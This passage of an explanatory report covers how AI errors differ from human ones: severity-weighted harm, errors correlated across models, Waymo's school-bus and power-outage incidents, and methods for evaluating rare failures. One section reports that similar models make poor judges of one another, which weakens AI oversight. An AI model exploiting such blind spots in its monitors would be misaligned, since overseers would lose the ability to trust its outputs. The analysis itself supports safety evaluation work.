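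However, an auxiliary factor matters when it is present in real use. Suppose a model can add perfectly but misreads a 3 as an 8 in a photographed receipt. An evaluator testing whether it can add should type the numbers in, but a customer who sends the photograph will still get the wrong total.

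## Why equal error rates can carry unequal risk

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that each misread 5% of X-rays. If one sometimes confuses two types of fracture and the other sometimes misses fractures altogether, the hospital should prefer the one that confuses types. The harm also depends on whether a colleague catches the mistake in time, and on whether every copy of the program makes the same mistake on the same day.

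Severity and the chance of being caught fit into one sum. For each kind of mistake, multiply how often it happens by the share that nobody catches and by the harm each uncaught one does, then add up the results:

harm = Σ rate × share uncaught × severity

In this invented example, a person and two programs each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases.

| | Mistakes | Share uncaught | Severity of each | Total harm |
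|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 10% | 1 | 5 |
| Program with more severe mistakes | 50 | 10% | 4 | 20 |
| Program with mistakes that are harder to catch | 50 | 60% | 1 | 30 |

A total count of failures doesn't show when they happened. Fifty blocked streets would be a nuisance if they were spread over a year, but could hold up a city's ambulances if they all happened on one evening.

### Mix-ups and missed cancers

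In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) tried to remove a classifier's worst mistakes without retraining it. They call a mistake "non-human" if it crosses an important boundary between categories, such as calling a cat a dog or a malignant mole benign. Confusing two breeds of cat or two kinds of benign mole counts as "human-like".

Their method for skin lesions has three stages:

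1. A network gives a probability to each of seven types of lesion and picks the most likely.
2. A second program looks at those probabilities and predicts whether the network is wrong.
3. If so, a third program predicts whether the mistake crosses the line between benign and malignant. If it predicts that too, the system switches to the most probable type on the other side of the line.

They tested it on 1,512 images:

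| | Network alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type | 1,198 | 1,262 |
| Wrong type, but on the right side of the line | 94 | 105 |
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that "non-human" errors fell by 34%, from 220 to 145, and describe this as a reduction in dangerous errors. But with the correction, false alarms fell by 78 while missed cancers rose by three. A false alarm may mean an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed melanoma can kill. If missing a cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm, the correction does more harm than good.

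On images of prostate tissue, the method reduced both kinds of serious error, with missed cancers falling from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52. On photographs of pets, it reduced confusions between cats and dogs from 1,843 to 1,702 out of 18,500.

The label "non-human" is misleading for the medical images. Dermatologists also mistake melanomas for harmless moles, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people may make some of these errors. In medicine, their method therefore targets severe errors, whether or not a person would make them. A simpler approach also does nearly as well as their three-stage system, which was right 90.4% of the time. The same kind of network, trained only to separate benign from malignant, was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original network.

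Recognising a mistake from the network's own probabilities is the hardest part, especially when the network is confident in a wrong answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the second program's predictions had a correlation with the network's actual errors of 0.42 on skin lesions and only 0.09 on prostate tissue.

### Mistakes that nobody is looking for

Organisations design their checks around the mistakes people make. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite research on face recognition in which people's errors came mostly from poor lighting and awkward angles, while programs were more likely to mistake two different people for the same person. A border agency that asks for a second opinion on every badly lit photograph will catch many of its officers' mistakes, but few of a program's if those happen on clear photographs.

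A hip-fracture detector outscored specialists but still needed new checks. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested it in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures in patients in the emergency department* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022). The program and five radiologists read 400 X-rays from a hospital in Adelaide, half of which showed a fracture. The program had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. An AUC of 1 would mean that every X-ray with a fracture scored higher than every one without.

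The program also did well on X-rays from Stanford, with an AUC of 0.980. But AUC measures only how well the scores rank X-rays with fractures above those without. To use the program, a hospital has to choose a cut-off score above which it treats an X-ray as showing a fracture. The cut-off chosen in Adelaide gave a substantially different balance of missed fractures and false alarms at Stanford. If every score at a new hospital were lower by the same small amount, the AUC would stay the same, but the program would miss more fractures at the old cut-off.

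The researchers then looked for unusual failures and found that the program made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which enlarges and deforms bone. Radiologists may also find deformed bones harder to read, so this kind of failure may already be familiar. However, a radiologist who finds an X-ray confusing can ask a colleague to look at it, while a program that only outputs a score can't ask for a second opinion. Staff who know that the program beat five radiologists may see no reason to check its score. The program was tested before clinical use, so the study can't show how many of its errors staff would have caught.

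Strange mistakes are sometimes easier to catch than ordinary ones. Anyone who looked would notice if the program reported a broken hip on an X-ray of a hand. The dangerous mistakes are those that a person wouldn't expect and that look like normal results, such as "no fracture". Language models often make such mistakes, and in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, people who checked models' answers often accepted wrong ones.

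### Three reviewers or three copies

A common safeguard is to have several reviewers vote. Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions and are wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If three people review each case and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, roughly a seventh as often. If the reviewers are instead three copies of one program that always give the same answer, the majority is wrong whenever the program is. Voting then leaves the error rate at 5%, even though each copy is as accurate as each person.

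Most groups of reviewers fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that all three reviewers give the same result on some share of the cases, with a 5% chance that it is wrong, and that they err independently on the rest.

| Share of cases on which they err as one | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 5% |

People's errors aren't independent either. In the 2020 experiment with mixed images, error consistency between two people averaged 0.331. If we use that figure as the share in this simple model, three people would give a wrong majority about 2.1% of the time. Replacing them with copies would roughly double that rate instead of multiplying it by seven.

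Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent reviewers a group is worth. If every pair among *n* reviewers has the same correlation *r* between their errors, a standard formula for this is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are only about as useful as two independent reviewers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI judge panels, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

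### How much language models' errors overlap

An organisation might hope to avoid this problem by using models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that idea using data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

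On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Every pair of models on the larger leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on the smaller one.

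When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate. Using a statistical model of the smaller leaderboard, the researchers estimated that this would happen about 60% of the time for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points, so switching suppliers would have helped little. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

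*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its similarity measure corrects for accuracy, as error consistency does, but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Similar errors make models worse at checking one another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to mark the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it failed to recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong.

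Like misclassification agreement, the 60% figure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that models share 60% of their errors. Mistakes in the official answers could inflate it. If the official answer is wrong, two good models may both give the right one, and the scoring will count this as a shared error. This would happen more often with more accurate models. No people answered the questions for comparison, and a tempting wrong option may attract people as well.

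*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has the same limitation but gives a sense of scale. It looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If each model had independently missed half the questions, the chance of even one such question would have been less than one in ten million. Some of the 160 were probably just very hard, but on some, all 37 models also chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

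These models are all at least a year old, but current ones also show signs of overlapping failures. For example, 15 of 18 failed the same spatial puzzle in Humanity's First Exam. A person who finds one model's weakness can also try it on others, as with the ring attack, which beat several Go programs.

Shared judgments can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case their low ratings were correct. But an applicant whom one model underrates has a much smaller chance of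 finding a firm that doesn't repeat the mistake.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has some of the best evidence that an AI system outperforms people at a dangerous task. On its safety website, it compares its crashes with a human baseline for the areas where it operates. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver.

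| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

Human drivers would have had about 50 crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about three. A September 2026 update covered 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 841 crashes, and Carscoops' headline, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), gives the percentage reduction for serious crashes.

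These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers also found a large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

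Waymo's human baseline comes from police reports. The company raises the figure for injuries to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, though it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is fair for comparing Waymo with current traffic but less useful to someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober, attentive driver.

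Waymo's crashes also differ in type from those of human drivers. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the human ones. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the front-to-rear crashes, another driver may have run into the back of a Waymo.

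A crash rate also leaves out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. The human baseline covers only ordinary streets, so the comparison doesn't extend to freeways, where Waymo has had some of its stranger failures.

### Driving past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

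According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past it.

All 3,067 cars with the new software had the fault. If one taxi driver misunderstands the law on school buses, that doesn't make the city's other drivers misunderstand it too. But Waymo could also send a correction to the whole fleet, which it did between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

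Waymo's correction may not have worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing.

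One of the Austin incidents shows how a human check can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

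Five non-Waymo vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Passing a stopped school bus is therefore a common human failure, but it would be odd for a person to stop correctly, wait, and then leave to be polite to the bus. The cause matters because the usual remedies for human drivers, such as fines and warning signs, won't correct a prediction error in software.

Other failures look less like human ones. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Five cars had entered closed freeway zones in Phoenix on one day in April. A tired driver might make this mistake, but seven cars making it in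 one region on one day suggests a shared cause.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case, in which an empty Waymo car detected flood water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. People also drive into floods, so the case is unusual mainly because Waymo had to recall 3,791 vehicles over it.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But an unsure car sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation and waited for the reply. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections.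 Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of all these stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

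*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

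This failure involved both uncaught mistakes and shared ones. Police and firefighters can normally clear a street by shouting at drivers or waving them on. With a driverless car, they may have to phone the company, and in this case its staff were busy with hundreds of other cars in the same situation.

Remote assistance is a sensible safeguard when one self-driving car needs help. Suppose that each of 829 cars independently needs help 1% of the time. On average, about eight will need it at once, and hardly ever more than 20, so 20 assistants will seem like plenty. But if a power cut makes 10% of the cars need help at the same moment, those 20 assistants will have 83 cars to help. Months of smooth operation would not have revealed this risk, because nothing had yet affected so many cars at once.

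The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that some of the cars were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam means moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". If he is right, no test of a single car's driving would have found the problem.

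Waymo says it has since set up alerts for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they might not be enough in an earthquake that also brought down the mobile network, because the cars might not be able to reach an assistant.

### Whether fewer injuries outweigh strange failures

Someone could reasonably reply that Waymo's crash record matters much more than any of this. Over 220.6 million miles, its cars had about 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, and 707 fewer crashes with any injury. The school-bus fault had caused no collisions by the time of the recall, and the power cut mostly caused delays. A city that banned the cars because their mistakes are strange would be accepting more injuries to avoid unfamiliar mistakes.

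The reply is strong even if we allow for rare disasters. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in 2025, it estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, and with the same advantage over human drivers, they would prevent about 22 serious crashes a year. If a shared failure, such as a fleet stuck across evacuation routes after an earthquake, happened once every ten years, it would have to cause harm equivalent to more than 220 serious crashes to cancel the benefit.

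But that calculation gives every serious crash equal weight, and people may not. Parents may find a small risk to children at a school bus harder to accept than a larger risk spread over all road users. A lower average also doesn't excuse a fault that the company could fix cheaply, so Waymo can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a duty to stop for school buses.

The calculation also depends on how likely a large shared failure is, which crash rates can't show. Waymo's margins of error come from a statistical method that treats crashes as independent of one another. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but not if a bad software release or a natural disaster could cause many crashes on the same day.

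Better data would settle much of the disagreement:

- **Violations per school bus encountered, for Waymo and for people.** Cameras on buses already record vehicles that pass illegally. Someone would also need to count those that stop, since 19 violations could be a high or a low rate.
- **The time and place of every long stop.** San Francisco has asked for this so that it can check which ones blocked emergency routes, but Waymo treats its detailed reports to the regulator as confidential.
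- **The harm done by delays.** A 40-minute wait for an ambulance can matter more than a dented door, yet only the dented door counts as a crash.
- **Results from each large disruption.** The 829 cars in the San Francisco power cut were closer to one test than to 829, because they had the same software and relied on the same remote assistants. Millions of ordinary miles say little about how the fleet would handle the next one.

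## Designing evaluations that find unfamiliar failures

Suppose a hospital pharmacy has a model that reads doctors' drug orders and either approves each one or sends it back with a question. On 500 past orders, the model and the hospital's pharmacists each make the right decision 92% of the time. The conclusions the hospital can draw from this tie depend on what it wants to decide.

If the model would replace a pharmacist, the hospital needs to compare it with pharmacists, because they are the alternative. But it should compare the harm each would do in the actual job, where a pharmacist can phone the ward about a puzzling order.

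If the model would assist a pharmacist, their separate scores don't measure how much it would help her. Suppose she makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 orders. A model that makes the same 80 mistakes matches her score but catches none of them. A weaker model that makes 150 mistakes, all on other orders, disagrees with her on 230 orders. If she rechecks those, she can correct all 80 of her mistakes. The hospital has to watch people use the model to learn whether she would.

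If the hospital wants to rule out a serious failure, such as approving ten times the safe dose, it needs an upper limit on how often the model does this. Knowing how often pharmacists make the same error helps the hospital choose an acceptable limit, but only tests of the model can show whether the model stays below it.

### What a human baseline needs

Human scores depend heavily on how researchers collect them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

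The researchers then tested 153 people on questions from ten of these benchmarks. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards were right 66.9% of the time. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time. Thirteen of 20 models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited time.

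Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question and the whole picture together, because a model receives them that way. They also recommend giving people and models the same answer options, since adding back the benchmarks' original options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Even then, the size of the picture on the screen can change the result. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is about 99%, but their participants reached only 61% and may have been unable to make out the details at the size shown. A model may therefore outscore people on such pictures only because the details were clearer in its input.

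An evaluation needs enough people answering each question, as well as enough in total, because an evaluator has to show that people almost never make an error before calling it an unfamiliar failure. If six people all answer a question correctly, as many as 39% of people could still get it wrong (at 95% confidence). An evaluator needs 59 correct answers and no wrong ones to show that fewer than 5% would. Recruiting that many people for every question is too expensive for most benchmarks, but an evaluator can pool similar questions or recruit extra people only for those that the model got wrong.

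People also disagree with benchmarks' official answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and what other people believe. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

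A model that scores 100% on such a task agrees with answers that many people reject, and some of a lower-scoring model's "errors" may be the answers most people would give. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole spread of human answers. They chose topics on which opinions differ, so their figures don't imply that a third of the answers in a mathematics benchmark are wrong. They also warn that people may disagree because a case is truly ambiguous or because the question is badly worded. Only the first kind of disagreement is informative about human judgment.

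*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a published standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, turns much of this into a checklist. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with the standard. Each report included some of the recommended details, but a few details were missing from all of them.

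### Why random cases miss rare failures

Suppose the pharmacy's model makes a dangerous mistake on one order in 10,000. The chance that 500 random orders include at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 4.9%

The test will miss the problem about 19 times out of 20, but a hospital that handles 1,000 orders a day would encounter it about 36 times a year.

If the test finds no dangerous mistakes, the hospital can calculate the highest rate that is still plausible. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in 500 orders is (1 − *p*)^500. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.6%, so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.6%, or six a day. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need to have about 30,000 orders checked without finding a dangerous mistake.

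Choosing cases deliberately can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose all the dangerous mistakes happen on orders for newborns, which make up 1% of orders, and the model gets 1% of those wrong. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. But if the hospital tests 500 orders for newborns instead of 500 random ones, its chance of seeing a dangerous mistake rises from 4.9% to 99.3%.

It is hard to know where to look. Experience with human mistakes might lead a pharmacist to check newborns' doses, but it wouldn't have led a Go player to check rings of stones. The calculation also assumes that future orders will resemble past ones and that mistakes happen independently. If a software update or a new order form causes the same mistake everywhere, last year's 30,000 orders without a mistake give little assurance about future orders.

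### Publishing every answer

The easiest improvement is to publish *item-level results*, meaning the model's answer to each question and, ideally, each person's answer. Anyone can then check which cases the model failed, whether people failed them too, and how bad the mistakes were.

Kang and colleagues plan to release their participants' 35,136 answers along with those of the 20 models. In their analysis, each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people missed even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, these questions came mainly from three benchmarks, including V\*. The models' errors were spread across many kinds of question. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models that read picture and question together. Studying one model's failures would therefore have given a buyer little idea where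 another would fail.

Publishing the complete results takes almost no extra work once the test is over, but developers may train models on the published questions, deliberately or not. To limit this, an evaluator can keep some questions private or show them only to auditors. A hospital would also have to remove patients' details before publishing. The main weakness is that even complete results cover only the cases somebody chose to test.

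### Changing one detail at a time

*Controlled variants* are copies of a case that differ in one respect, such as the wording or an irrelevant detail. They help an evaluator find the cause of a failure, as the red herrings in the economics exam did. If the pharmacy's model approves an overdose on a scanned form but flags the same order when someone types it, the model is probably misreading the form.

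Variants multiply the number of cases, and someone has to check that each change either preserves the right answer or alters it in a known way. People should also try the variants, because a rewording that confuses a model may confuse them too. The larger problem is that the evaluator has to guess which details might matter. A test that only changes patients' names, for example, won't reveal that a model misreads decimal points.

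### Searching for failures with a stated budget

An evaluator who doesn't know which details matter can have an adversary look for them. Researchers found the attacks on KataGo this way. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared random testing with such a search on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, turning the board around shouldn't change the score, so a large change reveals a mistake.

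Among random positions, the score changed by more than 0.75 in about 0.01% of cases. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the largest changes and keeps those with the worst results. In its first run, 0.09% of positions produced changes of more than 0.75, nine times the rate among random positions. The search was better only at finding serious mistakes, since changes of more than 0.05 were more common among the random positions.

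Information about a model's internals can make a search for failures more effective. Fluri and colleagues also tested a small language model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most changed half of its "no violation" predictions to "violation".

A search that finds no failures proves little unless readers know how hard the searchers tried. A report should therefore state how many attempts they made, how much computing or expert time they used, and whether they could see inside the model. "No failure found in 50,000 attempts by a team with full access" is much better evidence than "no failure found", though an adversary with more resources or skill might still find a failure.

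A search also can't show how often a failure will happen in ordinary use, because the searchers went looking for it. If an adversary finds an order that the pharmacy's model gets wrong, the hospital still has to find out whether doctors ever write orders like that.

### Checking answers that no one can grade

No human can reliably grade Leela's evaluation of a difficult chess position, and no one can yet grade a forecast for 2040. When nobody knows the right answer, an evaluator can still use a *consistency check*, which means looking for answers that can't all be right.

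A consistency check needs a rule about how the correct answers to related questions must fit together. For example, the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower over time. If a model forecasts a record of 9.5 seconds for 2032 and 9.6 seconds for 2036, at least one forecast must be wrong, even though nobody knows which.

Fluri and colleagues used such rules to test GPT-4's forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and rewording a question shouldn't change its answer. They also checked Bayes' rule, which for two events *A* and *B* requires

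P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*)

They then tried to correct one problem by telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The table shows how often GPT-4 broke each rule by a large margin.

| Rule | Original instructions | Told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
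| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction mostly solved its intended problem, but the other two did not improve. The increases are small enough to be due to chance, since the last row involves only 51 sets of questions. Even so, a developer who trains a model to pass one check can't assume that the model has become more consistent in general.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records. The researchers then made some of the records worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes, and had the model decide again. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A lawyer can see that something went wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision in any of them.

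GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but the method works on any model and takes little human effort because a computer can do most of the checking. People also give probabilities that don't add up, so an inconsistency isn't always an unfamiliar failure. To find out whether it is, an evaluator still has to give people the same questions.

The main weakness of consistency checks is that a model can be consistently wrong. A Go program that misjudges a ring of stones may misjudge its mirror image in the same way and pass the check. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing such checks is no reason to trust a model absolutely.

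### Predicting failures from a task's demands

An average score can't predict which questions a model will get wrong, so *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes what each question requires. It introduces 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

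The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

To test the approach, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time. The model's average score would manage this only half the time, because it is the same for every question. The program's figure fell to 81% for kinds of task it hadn't seen in training and 75% for new benchmarks. For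 o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it fell from 85% to 71%.

These results support Romero and colleagues' view that AI errors follow difficulty once researchers measure it well. They also make it practical to check a new task before using a model for it, since another model can rate the task's difficulty.

But the predictions rank one pair in four wrongly on new benchmarks, so they can't rule out a rare disaster. The method is least likely to predict a failure that has nothing to do with the 18 scales. Misreading a decimal point on a scanned form, for example, is hard to describe as a lack of logic or knowledge, and the scales don't cover pictures. An ability score is the difficulty at which a model fails half the time, so it doesn't show how often the model fails on much easier tasks.

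### Testing people and models together

If people will check a model's work, an evaluator needs to find out whether they notice its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how well a human–AI team does the task, whether people rely on the model when they should, and how well the team recovers from mistakes.

Results can depend on how a person and a model divide the work, which the model's solo score doesn't reflect. Kulveit and colleagues cite a creative writing experiment in which non-experts produced work closer to an expert's when they used a model to comment on their drafts. When experts had a model write the draft, their work got worse, apparently because they stuck too closely to that draft.

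To keep costs down, they suggest testing in three stages. Developers would test every version of a model alone, then try promising ones with simulated users, and use real participants only when a system is close to release. Simulated users are much cheaper, but they probably show less bias and fatigue than real ones. For example, tests with a simulated pharmacist who never gets tired would poorly predict what happens at the end of a night shift.

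Even a trial with real people will seldom include a rare failure by chance, so an evaluator can plant some of the model's known mistakes among its ordinary answers and count how many the participants catch. The trial should also last long enough for habits to form. A participant who knows she is in a study may check everything on the first day but stop checking after a month of nearly always correct answers.

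### What the pharmacy should ask for

The report on the pharmacy's model gives only two scores, 92% for the model and 92% for the pharmacists. With 500 orders, the model's true accuracy on orders like these could plausibly be from 89% to 94%, so the report should start by giving this range. It should also include how many pharmacists took part and whether they could look things up, as they do at work.

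Next, the hospital should ask for every answer. Suppose these show the following mistakes:

| | Typical pharmacist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a safe order | 26 | 30 |
| Misses a rare drug interaction | 14 | 5 |
| Approves a tenfold overdose | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

The model approved five of the 20 tenfold overdoses in the test. If the hospital gets 1,000 orders a day and one in 2,000 is a tenfold overdose, the model would approve about 46 overdoses a year. With only 20 test cases, the plausible range is about 16 to 90. The pharmacist's result is also uncertain, because someone who catches all 20 might still miss up to 14% of them in the long run.

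To investigate, the hospital has someone type out the 20 overdoses that were on scanned forms, and the model catches them all. To check the model's consistency, the hospital then takes 10,000 old orders that the model approved, multiplies each dose by ten on a copy of the form, and has the model review the copies. Hardly any drug is safe at both doses, so if the model approves both versions, one of the approvals is almost certainly wrong. This check needs no answer key and gives a far better estimate of how often the model fails than 20 cases can.

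A team should also try to make the system fail in ways that nobody has thought of. The hospital might give two pharmacists and a programmer two weeks and 20,000 attempts to get a dangerous order approved, and publish both these limits and what the team finds. The hospital should also plant some wrong approvals in a trial and count how many the pharmacists catch.

If the forms can't be replaced, the model shouldn't take over from a pharmacist, even though it tied with her. But it could read each order after she approves it and raise queries, without being able to overrule any. Since she misses 14 interactions and the model misses five, it would catch at least nine of hers. It would also raise up to 30 unnecessary queries. When it misses an overdose, the patient is no worse off than without the model, unless she has become less careful because she expects it to catch her mistakes. The trial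 should check whether this happens before the hospital relies on the arrangement.

### Measuring tasks in human time

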